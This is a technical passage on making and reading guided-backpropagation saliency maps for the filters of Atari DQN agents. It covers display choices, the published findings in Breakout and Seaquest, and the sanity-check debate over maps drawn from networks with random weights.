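Simonyan and colleagues displayed absolute values, which discard the sign. The guided map in the worked example, (2, −2, 0), becomes (2, 2, 0), so a pixel that raises the response when it brightens looks the same as one that lowers it. Keeping only positive values gives (2, 0, 0), which can hide the object that the filter detects. For example, if a filter responds to a dark gap in a bright wall, brightening the wall raises its response and brightening the gap lowers it. The positive values therefore lie on the wall, and the gap stays dark in the picture.

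Using different colours for positive and negative values preserves the sign. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) uses green for positive values and red for negative ones. It traces the outputs of several Atari agents rather than single filters, but the same display choices apply to filters. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, 2017) squares the gradients, which removes the sign and exaggerates differences, so a pixel with ten times the gradient of its neighbour gets a hundred times the value.

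The map has four layers, one for each frame in the stack, but most pictures show only one layer. Julia-XAI's *Getting started*, the guide to a set of visualisation packages, lists three ways to combine the colour channels of a photograph that also work for stacked frames: the sum, the square root of the summed squares, and the largest absolute value. Suppose a filter responds to objects that have just arrived, with positive weights in the newest frame and equal negative weights in the oldest. At one pixel, its map might have the values 3, 0, 0 and −3, from newest to oldest. The sum is 0, the square root of the summed squares is 4.2, and the largest absolute value is 3. The sum, which is the packages' default, would be zero across this filter's entire map.

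The other two ways of combining the frames keep the filter visible but put highlights where the ball used to be. If the ball moves three pixels between frames, the combined map can have bright spots three, six and nine pixels behind it. The map is normally blended with the newest frame, which has nothing at those places, so a viewer may conclude that the filter responds to empty space or to the ball's path.

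Rosynski and colleagues saw this separation when they drew the older frames of a Breakout agent's input one at a time. In each older frame's map, positive values lay on the ball's position at that time, and negative values surrounded its current position. Adding the maps would have cancelled some of these values, so the pictures normally showed only the newest frame. In such pictures, a filter that relies mostly on older frames looks weak or blank. Drawing all four frames side by side, each with its own part of the map, avoids both problems but takes more space.

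**Scaling.** A display needs values between 0 and 1, usually obtained by dividing the map by its largest absolute value. The brightest pixel is then always 1, so a filter that responded at 0.02 looks as strong as one that responded at 12. If the trace starts from 1, the difference is missing even before scaling. If it starts from the response, a first-layer filter's map is 600 times as strong at 12 as at 0.02, but this difference remains after scaling only if both maps are divided by the same number.

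A common divisor can make small values invisible. When 12 corresponds to full brightness, a value of 0.02 comes to 0.17%, which an ordinary display with 256 levels shows as black. It is probably best to use one divisor for all nine states of a filter and to print the response beside each picture.

Rosynski and colleagues tried two ways of scaling the maps in their videos. Scaling each frame separately made the highlights flash, while scaling all frames by the whole video gave smoother transitions but left some states visibly fainter. They suggest that the agent has rarely visited those states. Greydanus set the strength of each map by hand, using a number named "fudge factor" in his code. In one figure, he used 1 and 15 for the two gradient maps and 200 and 100 for the two maps made by his own method, so brightness can't be compared between the maps in that figure.

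Signed maps need more care because some programs rescale the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. If the values run from −1 to 3, zero becomes 0.25, and pixels with no influence are shown at a quarter of full brightness. Julia-XAI also offers a scale centred on zero, which gives these pixels the neutral middle colour. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of Zennit, another visualisation library, warns that normalisation can greatly affect how easy a heatmap is to interpret.

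Dividing a map by its maximum lets a single extreme pixel darken the rest. If one pixel has the value 10 and the others have at most 1, the others end up at a tenth of full brightness or less. Many programs therefore clip the highest values at a percentile, such as the 98th, and divide by that instead. This fails for a single first-layer unit, whose map is non-zero on at most 64 of the frame's 7,056 pixels, or 0.9%. The 98th percentile of such a map is zero, so the program would divide by zero. Computing the percentile within the unit's receptive field fixes this.

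Blurring turns scattered bright pixels into regions that are easier to see. TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, which documents a tool for explaining networks, gives a default blur radius of 5. This is large for an 84×84 frame in which the ball in Breakout is only a pixel or two across. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of five pixels lowers the peak of an isolated bright pixel to about 0.6% of its original value. Rescaling the brightness after the blur then turns the pixel into a bright blob much larger than the ball, whether it marks the ball or is just noise. Blurring a signed map also makes neighbouring positive and negative values cancel, so any blur should come after taking absolute values.

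Enlarging the map to the original screen size of 210×160 pixels makes the game easier to recognise. Each value then covers 2.5 rows and 1.9 columns, and interpolating between values makes the map look more detailed than it is. A colour background may also show differences that are missing from the network's greyscale input.

### Mixing the map with the frame

Let S be the frame and M the processed map, both with values between 0 and 1. The usual blend is a weighted average at each pixel:

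B = (1 − α)S + αM

The opacity α sets the map's share of the blend, from 0, where only the frame is visible, to 1, where only the map is. Most programs use a value near the middle. Rosynski and colleagues mixed the two equally, the display function in Seldon's documentation defaults to 0.5, and Julia-XAI uses 0.6. The code for *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) computes exactly this average with α = 0.5 for the colour screen, although its maps come from an attention module, not gradients.

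If the frame and the map are both grey, averaging them mixes up brightness and influence. With α = 0.5, a white brick with no influence gets the value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A black patch of background with the greatest possible influence gets 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same grey. This is a common case because Atari screens contain many bright objects on black. Drawing the map in its own colour solves the problem. For the processed frames, *visualization.py* in the same code puts the map in the green channel and the frame in the blue one, so the influential background appears pure green and the brick pure blue.

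The other way to combine the two is to multiply them:

B = S · M

Multiplying the frame by the map keeps the frame visible only where the map is strong, which removes distracting scenery. But a black pixel (S = 0) stays black however much it matters, so the picture cannot show any influence of a dark background. Multiplication also makes the result look like game objects even when the map contains none. If M were 1 everywhere, the product would be the frame, with every ball and brick sharply outlined. Captum, an open-source library for explaining neural networks, offers both a blended heat map and a masked image. Showing the map alone beside either one lets the reader see which shapes come from the map and which from the frame.

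Multiplying the pixels by the signed, unscaled map has a clearer meaning, at least for the plain gradient, because in a ReLU network without biases the products add up to the response. In the worked example, their sum is 2×3 − 3×1 − 1×2 = 1, which equals the target. The guided map gives 2×3 − 2×1 = 4, which is 3 too high because the guided rule left out the amount that h₂ subtracted from the target. The products of a guided map therefore cannot be treated as each pixel's share of the response.

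### The full procedure

The following pseudocode finds the k best states for one filter, traces the peak response in each and blends every frame of the stack with its own part of the map. It assumes greyscale frames with values between 0 and 1.

```
given: trained network, recorded states,
       filter f in layer L, number k, gap g, opacity alpha

# search
score[s] = largest value in f's feature map on state s
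peak[s]  = row and column of that value
top = the k best states with a score above 0, chosen from
      the highest down, at least g steps apart in an episode

# trace
for each s in top:
    run s through layers 1 to L, keeping each layer's
        values z before the ReLU
    R = zeros, in the shape of layer L's feature maps
    R[f, peak[s]] = score[s]
    for layer n = L down to 1:
        R = R sent back through the weights of layer n
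        if n > 1:
            set R to 0 wherever R <= 0 or z[n-1] <= 0
    G[s] = R                        # 84 x 84 x 4, signed

# blend
m = largest absolute value in all the maps G
if top is empty or m = 0: report "no map" and stop
for each s in top, for each of its four frames c:
    M = |G[s][c]| / m
    B[s][c] = (1 - alpha) * s[c] + alpha * M
    draw B[s][c] with M in a separate colour if possible
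    print score[s] beside it
```

Deleting the condition R <= 0 turns the trace into the plain gradient, and deleting the condition on z turns it into the deconvnet. Running all three rules on the same state takes little extra work and shows how much the picture depends on the choice of rule.

In some deep learning libraries, the usual way to change the backward rule is to attach a function to every ReLU layer. If the network's code applies the ReLU as a plain function instead of declaring it as a layer, the attached function never runs and the program returns the plain gradient. This common error produces no warning, but the three-pixel example can detect it. Written in the same style as the real network, the example should return (2, −2, 0), but with the error it returns (2, −3, −1).

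To reproduce a published blend, a reader needs the settings of all three stages. A caption could list them like this: "Breakout, third layer, filter 17, end of training. Best of 50,000 evaluation states by maximum activation; response 12.0 at row 3, column 5. Guided backpropagation from that unit, starting signal equal to the response. Absolute values, newest frame only, divided by the largest value over the filter's nine best states. No clipping, blur or resizing; α = 0.5, map in green." Each unprocessed map takes only 113 kilobytes at four bytes per value, so authors can publish the maps with the pictures and let readers try other settings.

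## What the pictures have shown in game-playing networks

Most published pictures of Atari agents use only part of the search, trace and blend procedure. Some start from a filter, others from whichever unit responds most at that moment, and many from the network's output. If the ball is bright in a map that starts from a filter, the ball's pixels affect that filter. When the map starts from a Q-value, a bright ball shows that its pixels affect the Q-value, but not which filter responds to them, because all 160 filters can contribute to that estimate.

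Five studies published between 2018 and 2021 take different approaches. Such and colleagues compared agents from seven training algorithms, partly by searching for the screens that activate single filters. Wang, Gou and colleagues (*DQNViz*, 2019) built a system for following a DQN through its training on Breakout. Rosynski and colleagues traced the outputs of several agents back to the screen. Seng, Zhang and Shi (*Visual Analysis of Deep Q-network*, 2021) drew a box around the region seen by the most active unit. Dammann (*Deep Q-Learning and Explainable AI*, 2021) followed individual first-layer filters through training.

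| Study | Agents | Games | Where the picture starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such and colleagues, 2018 | DQN, its variants and others | 55 games | One filter |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | DQN | Breakout | Probably units or filters inside the network |
| Rosynski and colleagues, 2020 | DQN variants and others | Breakout, Seaquest | The output |
| Seng and colleagues, 2021 | DQN | Pong, Breakout | The most active third-layer unit (box); not stated for the guided map |
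| Dammann, 2021 | DQN variants | Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Beamrider | First-layer filters and, in separate maps, the output |

### Lines, motion and screen edges in the first layer

Dammann trained a double DQN, a variant that reduces the DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values, on Breakout for three million steps. At several points in training, he printed the weights and feature maps of two first-layer filters. In one filter, the strongest weights are at the top right in the first frame and shift towards the bottom left over the other three. Dammann thinks this filter detects objects moving down and to the left. The other filter responds to horizontal lines, such as the paddle and the borders of the bricks.

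Both readings rest partly on the weights, which are the same in every state, so they are more reliable than a reading of one highlighted frame. But the motion reading depends on the frames running from oldest to newest. In the opposite order, the same weights would favour an object moving up and to the right. The window is also only eight pixels wide, so a small object that stays inside it for all four frames can move at most 7/3 (about 2.3) pixels per frame along each axis. A large bright area that fills the window will also activate the filter, unless negative weights cancel the effect. Until about 1.5 million steps, this filter's map also picked up the line at the top of the screen. Dammann warns that filters are often ambiguous and may detect more than one thing.

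In other games, Such and colleagues found first-layer filters that respond to blinking objects and others that respond to the edges of the screen. They suggest that the screen-edge filters serve as location anchors, which would help the network locate other objects. But the edge of the screen can also be a strong boundary between light and dark, so an ordinary edge detector may respond most strongly there without helping the network locate anything. A DQN also has less need for such anchors, because the layer after the convolutions has separate weights for each position in the feature maps.

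An agent can play well without filters this orderly or readable. Two of the seven algorithms that Such and colleagues compared are evolutionary. They make random changes to a network's weights and favour those that raise the score, without passing any error signal back to the filters. The evolved filters looked less regular than the gradient-trained ones, even in games where the evolved agents played about as well.

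The two groups also weighted the four frames differently. Averaging over a sample of games, Such and colleagues found that the other gradient-trained agents they checked emphasised the newest frame, as the DQN did, while the evolved agents showed no clear preference for any frame. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, does not explain the difference, since one of the evolutionary algorithms also used it. The researchers suggest that the newest frame influences the gradients more. If so, the emphasis on that frame comes from the training method as well as the demands of the games.

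### A submarine filter in the third layer

The clearest example above the first layer comes from Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. Such and colleagues made videos that show the game beside the activations of all the network's units. While watching an agent trained with Ape-X, a high-scoring variant of DQN, they noticed a third-layer filter that seemed to respond to submarines. They then ran their patch search on the filter and found that the patches that activated it most contained submarines. They found no comparably specialised filter in the evolved agents, whose activations seemed more spread out.

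The search was a useful check because it could have contradicted the impression from the video, but the strength of its evidence depends on how common submarines are. A third-layer patch covers almost a fifth of the frame, and a strong response is unlikely to come from empty water. If half of all patches with something in them include a submarine, nine independent patches would all include one by chance with a probability of 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, so a match on all nine would be convincing. But if the nine patches came from the same second of play, they would show nearly the same scene, and the probability would be close to 50%. Comparing them with patches drawn at random from the same play would show how surprising the submarines are.

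The researchers were also searching for a match to an idea they already had. Submarines appear with water, bubbles, fish and torpedoes, so the crops alone can't show which of these caused the response.

Images built by gradient ascent showed signs of game features in layers beyond the convolutions. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the image for one unit in Rainbow's first fully connected layer appeared to contain the lanes. Rainbow is a DQN variant that predicts a probability for each of many possible amounts of future reward. In Seaquest, the image for its first output unit, which stands for a low reward, seemed to show the position of submarines and the seabed. The images for an ordinary DQN's outputs showed nothing comparable, perhaps because a Q-value combines good and bad prospects in one number, while each Rainbow output stands for one amount of future reward.

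### A box around the most active unit

Seng and colleagues built a system that starts from states instead of filters. They saved 10,000 states from the replay memory near the end of training and arranged them on a flat map by the activations of the 512 units after the convolutions. Clicking on a state brings up two pictures. One has a red box around the receptive field of the most active unit in the third layer, and the other blends the state with a guided backpropagation map.

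In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the box contained the ball during normal play and the opponent's paddle between points, when no ball was on the screen. In Breakout, the box contained the ball whenever one was on the screen. Seng and colleagues conclude that the receptive field captures the ball's position.

A box placed at random would contain a ball at mid-screen 51% of the time. A third-layer unit in row i covers pixel rows 8i to 8i + 35, so its receptive field includes pixel row 42, in the middle of the frame, when i is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The same five values work for pixel column 42. The ball is therefore inside the receptive field at 5×5 = 25 of the 49 positions.

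| Position of the ball (row, column) | Boxes that contain it | Chance for a random box |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the screen (42, 42) | 5×5 = 25 of 49 | 51% |
| Near the top (18, 42) | 3×5 = 15 of 49 | 31% |
| Near the right edge (42, 80) | 5×1 = 5 of 49 | 10% |
| Bottom right corner (80, 80) | 1×1 = 1 of 49 | 2% |

A single box around a mid-screen ball is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to the ball, though a long run of such boxes is stronger evidence. Seng and colleagues print about ten Breakout boxes, and ten randomly placed boxes would all contain the ball at most 0.1% of the time. But this only rules out random placement. If the most active unit usually responds to the wall of bricks, the box will stay in the upper part of the screen, where the ball also spends much of its time. The states are also examples picked from the map, not a random sample.

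The 10,000 saved states would allow a fairer test. One could count how often the box contains the ball, then count again with each box paired with the ball's position from a different, randomly chosen state. The second count would still include overlaps that occur because the boxes and the ball tend to be in the same part of the screen. The test would show that the box follows the ball only if the first count were clearly higher than the second.

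In one Pong state where the agent missed the ball, the ball was outside the box. Seng and colleagues conclude that this caused the miss, but that doesn't follow. The agent's paddle is on the right, so a ball that gets past it is near the right edge, where only about one box in ten would contain it by chance. The later layers also receive the output of all 3,136 third-layer units, not just the strongest, and each of the 64 filters has at least one unit whose receptive field contains the ball, wherever it is.

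The box is even less informative about any particular filter. The strongest unit can belong to a different filter in each state, and a filter with generally large activations can contain the strongest unit in many states, whatever is on the screen. Finding the strongest position separately for each filter, as in the search for top-activating states, avoids this problem.

Seng and colleagues judged importance in the blended pictures by how dark the pixels were in the guided map. They ranked the ball first in both Pong and Breakout. In Pong, they ranked the opponent's paddle second, but testing whether agents depend on it requires experiments that change the screen. In Breakout, they ranked the player's paddle second, and the bricks also show up once only a few are left.

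This ranking depends on how one combines the pixel values. Suppose the ball covers two pixels with a value of 1.0 each and the paddle covers eight at 0.5 each. The ball has the darkest pixels, but the paddle has the larger total, at 4 to 2. Edges could also explain the result for the bricks more simply than a change in their importance. Many filters respond to edges, and an isolated brick has an edge on every side, while a brick in a full wall has neighbours of similar brightness.

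### Maps that start from the output

Rosynski and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to the outputs of several agents. One was a dueling double DQN, whose network splits after the convolutions into two streams. The value stream estimates how good the state is, and the advantage stream estimates how much better or worse each action is than the others. The researchers applied the method to each stream separately and to the final Q-values.

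In Breakout, the map highlighted the ball clearly but the agent's paddle only weakly. It also highlighted the place at the top of the wall where the ball was about to break through. A ball that gets above the wall can bounce between the ceiling and the bricks and earn many points. The breakthrough area was highlighted more strongly in the value stream, and the paddle slightly more strongly in the advantage stream. This makes sense, because a nearly open wall makes the whole state valuable, while the paddle's position helps determine which way to move.

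In the older frames, as described above, the values were positive at the ball's old positions and negative around its current one. This is what one would expect from a network that compares positions over time to work out the ball's direction, and it fits the motion filter that Dammann described in the first layer. In the other agents, including the recurrent one, the signs did not depend on the age of the frame in this way, and negative values surrounded the objects.

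In Seaquest, the same type of agent learned a limited strategy of staying at one depth and shooting left or right when something appeared there. The guided map had strong values around a fish at the submarine's depth and hardly any around two fish elsewhere. Rosynski and colleagues infer that the agent had memorised a routine and would cope badly if the fish changed course. The map is consistent with the behaviour they observed, but they did not test the prediction by altering the fish's paths.

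In a state where the submarine had run out of oxygen, the value stream's map highlighted the oxygen bar, although the agent had never learned to surface. Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the agent recognised the bar as a sign that the game was about to end but had not learned what to do about it. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal generated states for their own Seaquest agent and found that it had not learned to surface either.

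The structure of a dueling network explains how this can happen. It computes

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

where V is the output of the value stream and A that of the advantage stream. Changing V adds the same amount to every action's Q-value and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose the Q-values of three actions are 5, 4 and 2, and a low oxygen bar reduces V by 3. They become 2, 1 and −1, and the agent still picks the first action. A pixel that affects only the value stream can therefore be bright in a map of the Q-value and have no effect on the agent's choice of action.

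The trace was most useful in practice for finding programming errors. While Rosynski and colleagues were developing a recurrent agent for Seaquest, one version scored 3,000 to 3,500 points, about as much as a comparable network without errors. The map of its value stream was strong but chaotic, while the advantage stream's map looked normal. This led them to two mistakes, one in how they had connected a layer and one where the two streams merged. Another agent was not learning, and its maps from the output were blank. Tracing from each layer in turn showed that the first three had begun to learn but the ones above had not. When they replaced the upper layers with a different type, the agent began to learn. These cases are better evidence than a plausible-looking highlight, because the researchers could check the diagnosis by inspecting or changing the network.

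Rosynski and colleagues had less success connecting the highlights to particular actions. Grad-CAM weights each filter's feature map by its average influence on a chosen output and adds up the maps. The researchers expected it to emphasise a fish that the submarine was avoiding or chasing, but they found no such relationship.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, another way of tracing an output, passes back shares of the output's score instead of gradients. *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer Wise Relevance Propagation* describes a version that follows only the most relevant neurons in each convolutional layer. This is meant to make the map more selective, since a map that includes every possible cause tends to highlight very different parts of the screen. The resulting map comes closer than an ordinary map of a Q-value to showing what the filters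 respond to, but it still explains the agent's decision rather than a filter's general behaviour.

### Changes during training

In their slides on DQNViz, Wang and colleagues ask which strategies the agent learns, when it learns them and which part of the network is responsible. The slides include guided backpropagation pictures from epochs 0, 10 and 120 of training on Breakout. Two of the DQNViz team also worked on a related patent application, *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning* (Gou, Yang and Zhang, 2019), which describes a display for a short segment of play. One chart represents the network's "processing elements", and another shows the average state of the game, a saliency map of these elements, or both. This suggests that such pictures start from units or filters rather than Q-values, although the claims don't define "processing elements".

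The improvement that Wang and colleagues measured came from a different part of the system, which finds patterns in the agent's moves. They saw that the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same moves, and that random actions could free it but could also spoil a deliberate move, so they tried inserting random actions only when the agent was repeating itself. This did not require knowing what any filter detected. Over 25,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, it gave a total reward of 4,899 with 503 random actions. Choosing 5% of actions at random gave 4,199 with 1,269 random actions, and choosing 2% gave 3,781 with 492. For recurrent agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let users change things and observe the effect to work out what the network's memory cells had stored.

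Dammann found that the horizontal-line filter in Breakout was recognisable after 0.5 million steps, while the motion filter took about 1.5 million. He suggests that the ball is so small that it is neglected early in training. Once the filters had formed, their general appearance changed little, but the weights in every layer kept changing at a roughly constant rate. These two observations are compatible because a filter can grow stronger without changing its pattern.

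The maps that Dammann traced from the output kept changing for longer. In Ms. Pac-Man, they first outlined the whole maze. In two late-game states, they had narrowed to the area around the player by three million steps. At the start of a game, with food in every direction and the enemies far away, the maps never developed a clear pattern during training.

In Beamrider, a game about shooting approaching spaceships, the agent got worse halfway through training and lost around 30% of its score. When the agent was at its best, the output map covered the horizon, the lanes and, to some extent, the player. By the end, the map had shifted mainly to the top of the screen. The two first-layer filters that Dammann shows kept their form throughout. He takes this as a hint that the forgetting happened in deeper layers, which is plausible, though two filters out of 32 are a small sample.

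He also tested how useful the filters learned in one game are in another. He copied the convolutional layers of a Breakout agent into new agents and trained only the layers above them. The Ms. Pac-Man agent learned, but clearly less well than one trained normally. The Beamrider agent learned almost nothing. When he let the copied filters change too, both agents eventually reached the normal level.

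To explain the failure, Dammann fed a Beamrider screen to the Breakout agent and displayed all 32 first-layer feature maps. He saw responses to horizontal lines and to the player but none to the enemies in front of the player, even though they are about the size of the Breakout ball and move similarly. The explanation is reasonable, because later layers cannot recover enemies that the first layer loses. But it relies on inspecting one screen by eye, and a response too weak to see might still carry some information. The second and third layers were also frozen and could have caused the failure.

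Some features may appear before the agent plays well. Rosynski and colleagues got readable pictures from a Seaquest agent after 325 episodes, when three quarters of all its moves so far had been chosen at random. They used a variant of Grad-CAM that discards negative gradients. The score did not show that the agent was learning until about 1,500 episodes, and they recommend such pictures as an early check on whether a network is learning. But a filter with random weights can also respond to a bright object on a dark background, so the check also needs pictures from the untrained network for comparison.

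### What recurs across layers and games

In Breakout, Dammann found a first-layer filter that seems to follow the ball's motion, Seng and colleagues found the ball in the receptive field of the strongest third-layer unit, and Rosynski and colleagues found it in maps of the output. These studies used different agents and procedures, so their agreement has some value as evidence. But the Breakout screen contains little besides a ball, a paddle, bricks and a border. Almost any network that learns the game has to respond to the ball somewhere, and any method that highlights small, bright objects would also highlight the ball.

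Highlights are more informative when they fall on areas that a viewer who didn't know the rules would not pick out as important. The oxygen bar in Seaquest is a display at the bottom of the screen, and the breakthrough area in Breakout matters only because of what may happen there later. In a different Seaquest agent, Rosynski and colleagues saw the value stream's map highlight the display of rescued divers when all six were on board, which is when surfacing earns a bonus. All three examples come from maps of the output, so they don't show which filters supply the information.

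The examples of single filters fit the progression that Zeiler and Fergus saw in networks trained on photographs, from edges in the lower layers to objects higher up. The first-layer examples are lines, screen edges, blinking and motion, and the third-layer example is a submarine. There is no example from the second layer, and a search of recorded play confirmed only one from the third. Such et al. and Dammann each describe only a few of the 160 filters in a network, chosen because they were easy to interpret. A more informative study would have several people describe every filter in one layer from the states that activate it most, then test whether the descriptions predict the filter's response to new screens. Repeating this for separate training runs on Seaquest would show whether agents regularly learn a submarine filter or whether it is peculiar to one agent.

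## Whether guided backpropagation shows the filter or only the frame

The ball is bright in the published guided backpropagation maps of Breakout agents. This may be because the network has learned to detect the ball, or because guided backpropagation outlines anything on the screen. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) give reason to suspect the second explanation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They show that guided backpropagation partly redraws its input, even in a network with random weights.

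### How random weights redraw an image

Their proof starts with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer with a score for each class of image. Every weight is an independent random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and there are no biases. For one patch y of the image, the guided map of a class score is proportional to

Σ max(0, vᵢ) · [wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

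where wᵢ stands for the weights of filter i, wᵢ·y for its weighted sum over the patch, and vᵢ for the weight that connects its response to the class score. The square bracket keeps only the filters that fire on this patch.

A random filter fires when its weights happen to point towards the patch rather than away from it. Over many filters that fire, everything else in their weights cancels, and the average is a copy of the patch:

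average of wᵢ = √(2/π) · c · y/‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the weights, and ‖y‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. The copies from overlapping patches add up to the image if the patches have similar lengths.

Suppose the patch is a bright pixel beside a black one, y = (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), each occurring once with v = 1 and once with v = −1. Only (1, 2) and (1, −2) fire. Guided backpropagation adds their copies with v = 1, which gives (1, 2) + (1, −2) = (2, 0), the patch at double strength. The plain gradient also includes their copies with v = −1, so the sum is (0, 0). The deconvnet leaves out the copies with v = −1 but includes all four filters, whether they fire or not, and its sum is also (0, 0). In a real random network the cancellation is incomplete, and Nie and colleagues prove that the plain gradient and the deconvnet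 then produce noise. Redrawing the patch therefore requires both conditions of the guided rule, that the filter fires and that v is positive.

It also needs many filters, and larger filters require more of them. For filters with 3×3×3 = 27 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Local connections matter because a filter that covers a small patch has few weights, whereas a unit connected to the whole image has far too many for the cancellation to work.

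They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters, the guided backpropagation map showed the cat, while the other two rules gave noise. In a random network without local connections, all three gave noise. The cat became clearer as they raised the number of filters from 8 to 64. Even 70,000 fully connected units, tested on a smaller version of the photograph, did not show the cat as clearly as the 64 filters did.

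After training, filters respond only to some kinds of patch, so the other patches drop out of the map, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery. In VGG-16, a trained 16-layer classifier, guided maps for different classes were almost the same, while the plain gradients differed greatly. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The alteration changed the plain gradient a lot but hardly changed the guided map.

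Another of their experiments, which combined trained and random layers in VGG-16, is more encouraging for anyone studying filters because it shows that the guided map depends on the weights, mainly those of the early layers. The map lost more of the background as more of the convolutional layers at the bottom were trained, but training the fully connected layers at the top made no difference. When only one layer was randomised, the map blurred if it was the first layer, stayed sharp but full of background if it was a middle layer, and stayed sharp and free of background if it was a late convolutional layer.

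### Randomising the weights of a classifier

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a general test that compares the saliency maps for the same image before and after replacing the network's weights with random ones. If the two maps look alike, the original map cannot explain what the network has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of trained networks in two ways, from the top layer down until no trained weights remained, and one layer at a time. It also compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The networks included Inception v3, a deep network that classifies photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The maps were compared using rank correlation, with and without the signs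 of their values, and two measures of visual similarity.

The plain gradient changed under these tests. They reported that the guided map did not change, however much of the network they randomised. With shuffled labels it changed visibly, but it still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted it. In a medical example, the guided map of a network trained to estimate age from skeletal X-rays was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights.

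Part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which kept the guided maps identical when early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps and confirmed the bug. The claim that guided maps never change is therefore wrong for the early layers, which matter most for a DQN's filters. Sixt and colleagues did confirm that the guided map stays the same when only the last layer of VGG-16 is randomised.

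Sixt and colleagues also explain why several related methods fail. Many of these methods pass only positive quantities backwards, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices turns almost any starting signal into the same pattern, so the top layers can change only its strength. Their proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which keeps the negative weights but removes negative signals. For that method, they refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, which agrees with their own results.

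Adebayo and colleagues also found that, for two methods that multiply the gradient by the image or do something similar, randomising the top layers destroyed the agreement in sign between the old and new maps but left their absolute values similar. A blend usually shows absolute values, so it can hide a change that the signed map would reveal.

### Objections to the tests

Two saliency maps can also look alike because both are correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A correct map of a trained network highlights the digit, and the map of a random network may highlight it too, so their similarity is not evidence against the method.

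To remove this ambiguity, they made up tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they cut away half of the digit in about half of the images and trained a network to recognise the cut images. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. They also paired small photographs of objects from two groups, such as an espresso from the first and a baboon from the second, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. This network's guided map highlighted the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one not yet trained on the pairs highlighted both objects. Plain gradient maps did equally well.

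These experiments show that a guided map can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it usually does, because Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the trained and random networks would differ. They conclude that randomisation may be too weak a test to separate good methods from bad ones.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that random weights often give nearly identical pictures, but argues that the maps represent the information a network uses in its decision, not the importance of each pixel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity checks. The test is still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025),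 which applies it to a new kind of image classifier.

Rosynski and colleagues reject the claim that guided backpropagation works as an edge detector when applied to game-playing agents. Their list of experiments includes no test with random weights, so their evidence is the pictures themselves. Some of these are hard to explain as edge detection. In Seaquest, the method mainly shows the fish at the submarine's depth, whereas an edge detector would have drawn all three fish. In Breakout, it shows the ball more clearly than the paddle, whereas an edge detector would have drawn both equally clearly.

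Rosynski and colleagues' maps of the older frames in Breakout are mixed evidence. Redrawing of the input frame could explain the positive values at the ball's old positions, but not the negative values around its current position, where the older frames contained no ball. Those negative values probably come from learned weights. They also found that the contrast between positive and negative values grew stronger the better the agent was trained. They compare the pattern to a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector with a positive centre and negative surroundings, and suggest that the network has learned a similar pattern for whole objects. Maps from an untrained agent on the same frames would have tested more directly whether the method only redraws the frame.

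### What carries over to a filter

Most of these tests start from a class score at the top of a deep network. A filter's map starts lower down, at the filter itself, and the layers above play no part in computing it. Randomising a DQN's output layer and its 512-unit layer therefore leaves the map of every convolutional filter unchanged. This doesn't count against the method, because those weights don't affect the filters' responses either. The relevant test for a filter randomises its own weights and those of all the layers below it.

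A filter's map also passes through fewer ReLUs, and the removal of negative signals at each ReLU is what makes guided maps alike. Take two filters in the same layer with independent random weights, and trace both from the same position. Their weights have a cosine similarity of about zero, which means that they have no pattern in common. After the negative values are gone, only zeros and positive numbers remain, and two such lists always overlap to some extent. For Gaussian weights and wide layers, a similarity of ρ before the ReLU becomes

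[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

after it. Starting from ρ = 0, the first ReLU gives 1/π = 0.32. The next layer's weights roughly preserve this value, the next ReLU raises it again, and so on.

| Start of the trace | ReLUs on the way down | Similarity after the last one |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer filter | 0 | 0 |
| Second-layer filter | 1 | 0.32 |
| Third-layer filter | 2 | 0.49 |
| Q-value of a DQN | 4 | 0.68 |
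| Class score of VGG-16 | 15 | 0.92 |

With the plain gradient, the similarity would stay near zero at every depth. Guided maps of unrelated classes in VGG-16 should therefore be nearly the same, as Nie and colleagues observed. The guided maps of two third-layer filters in a DQN, however, should differ noticeably.

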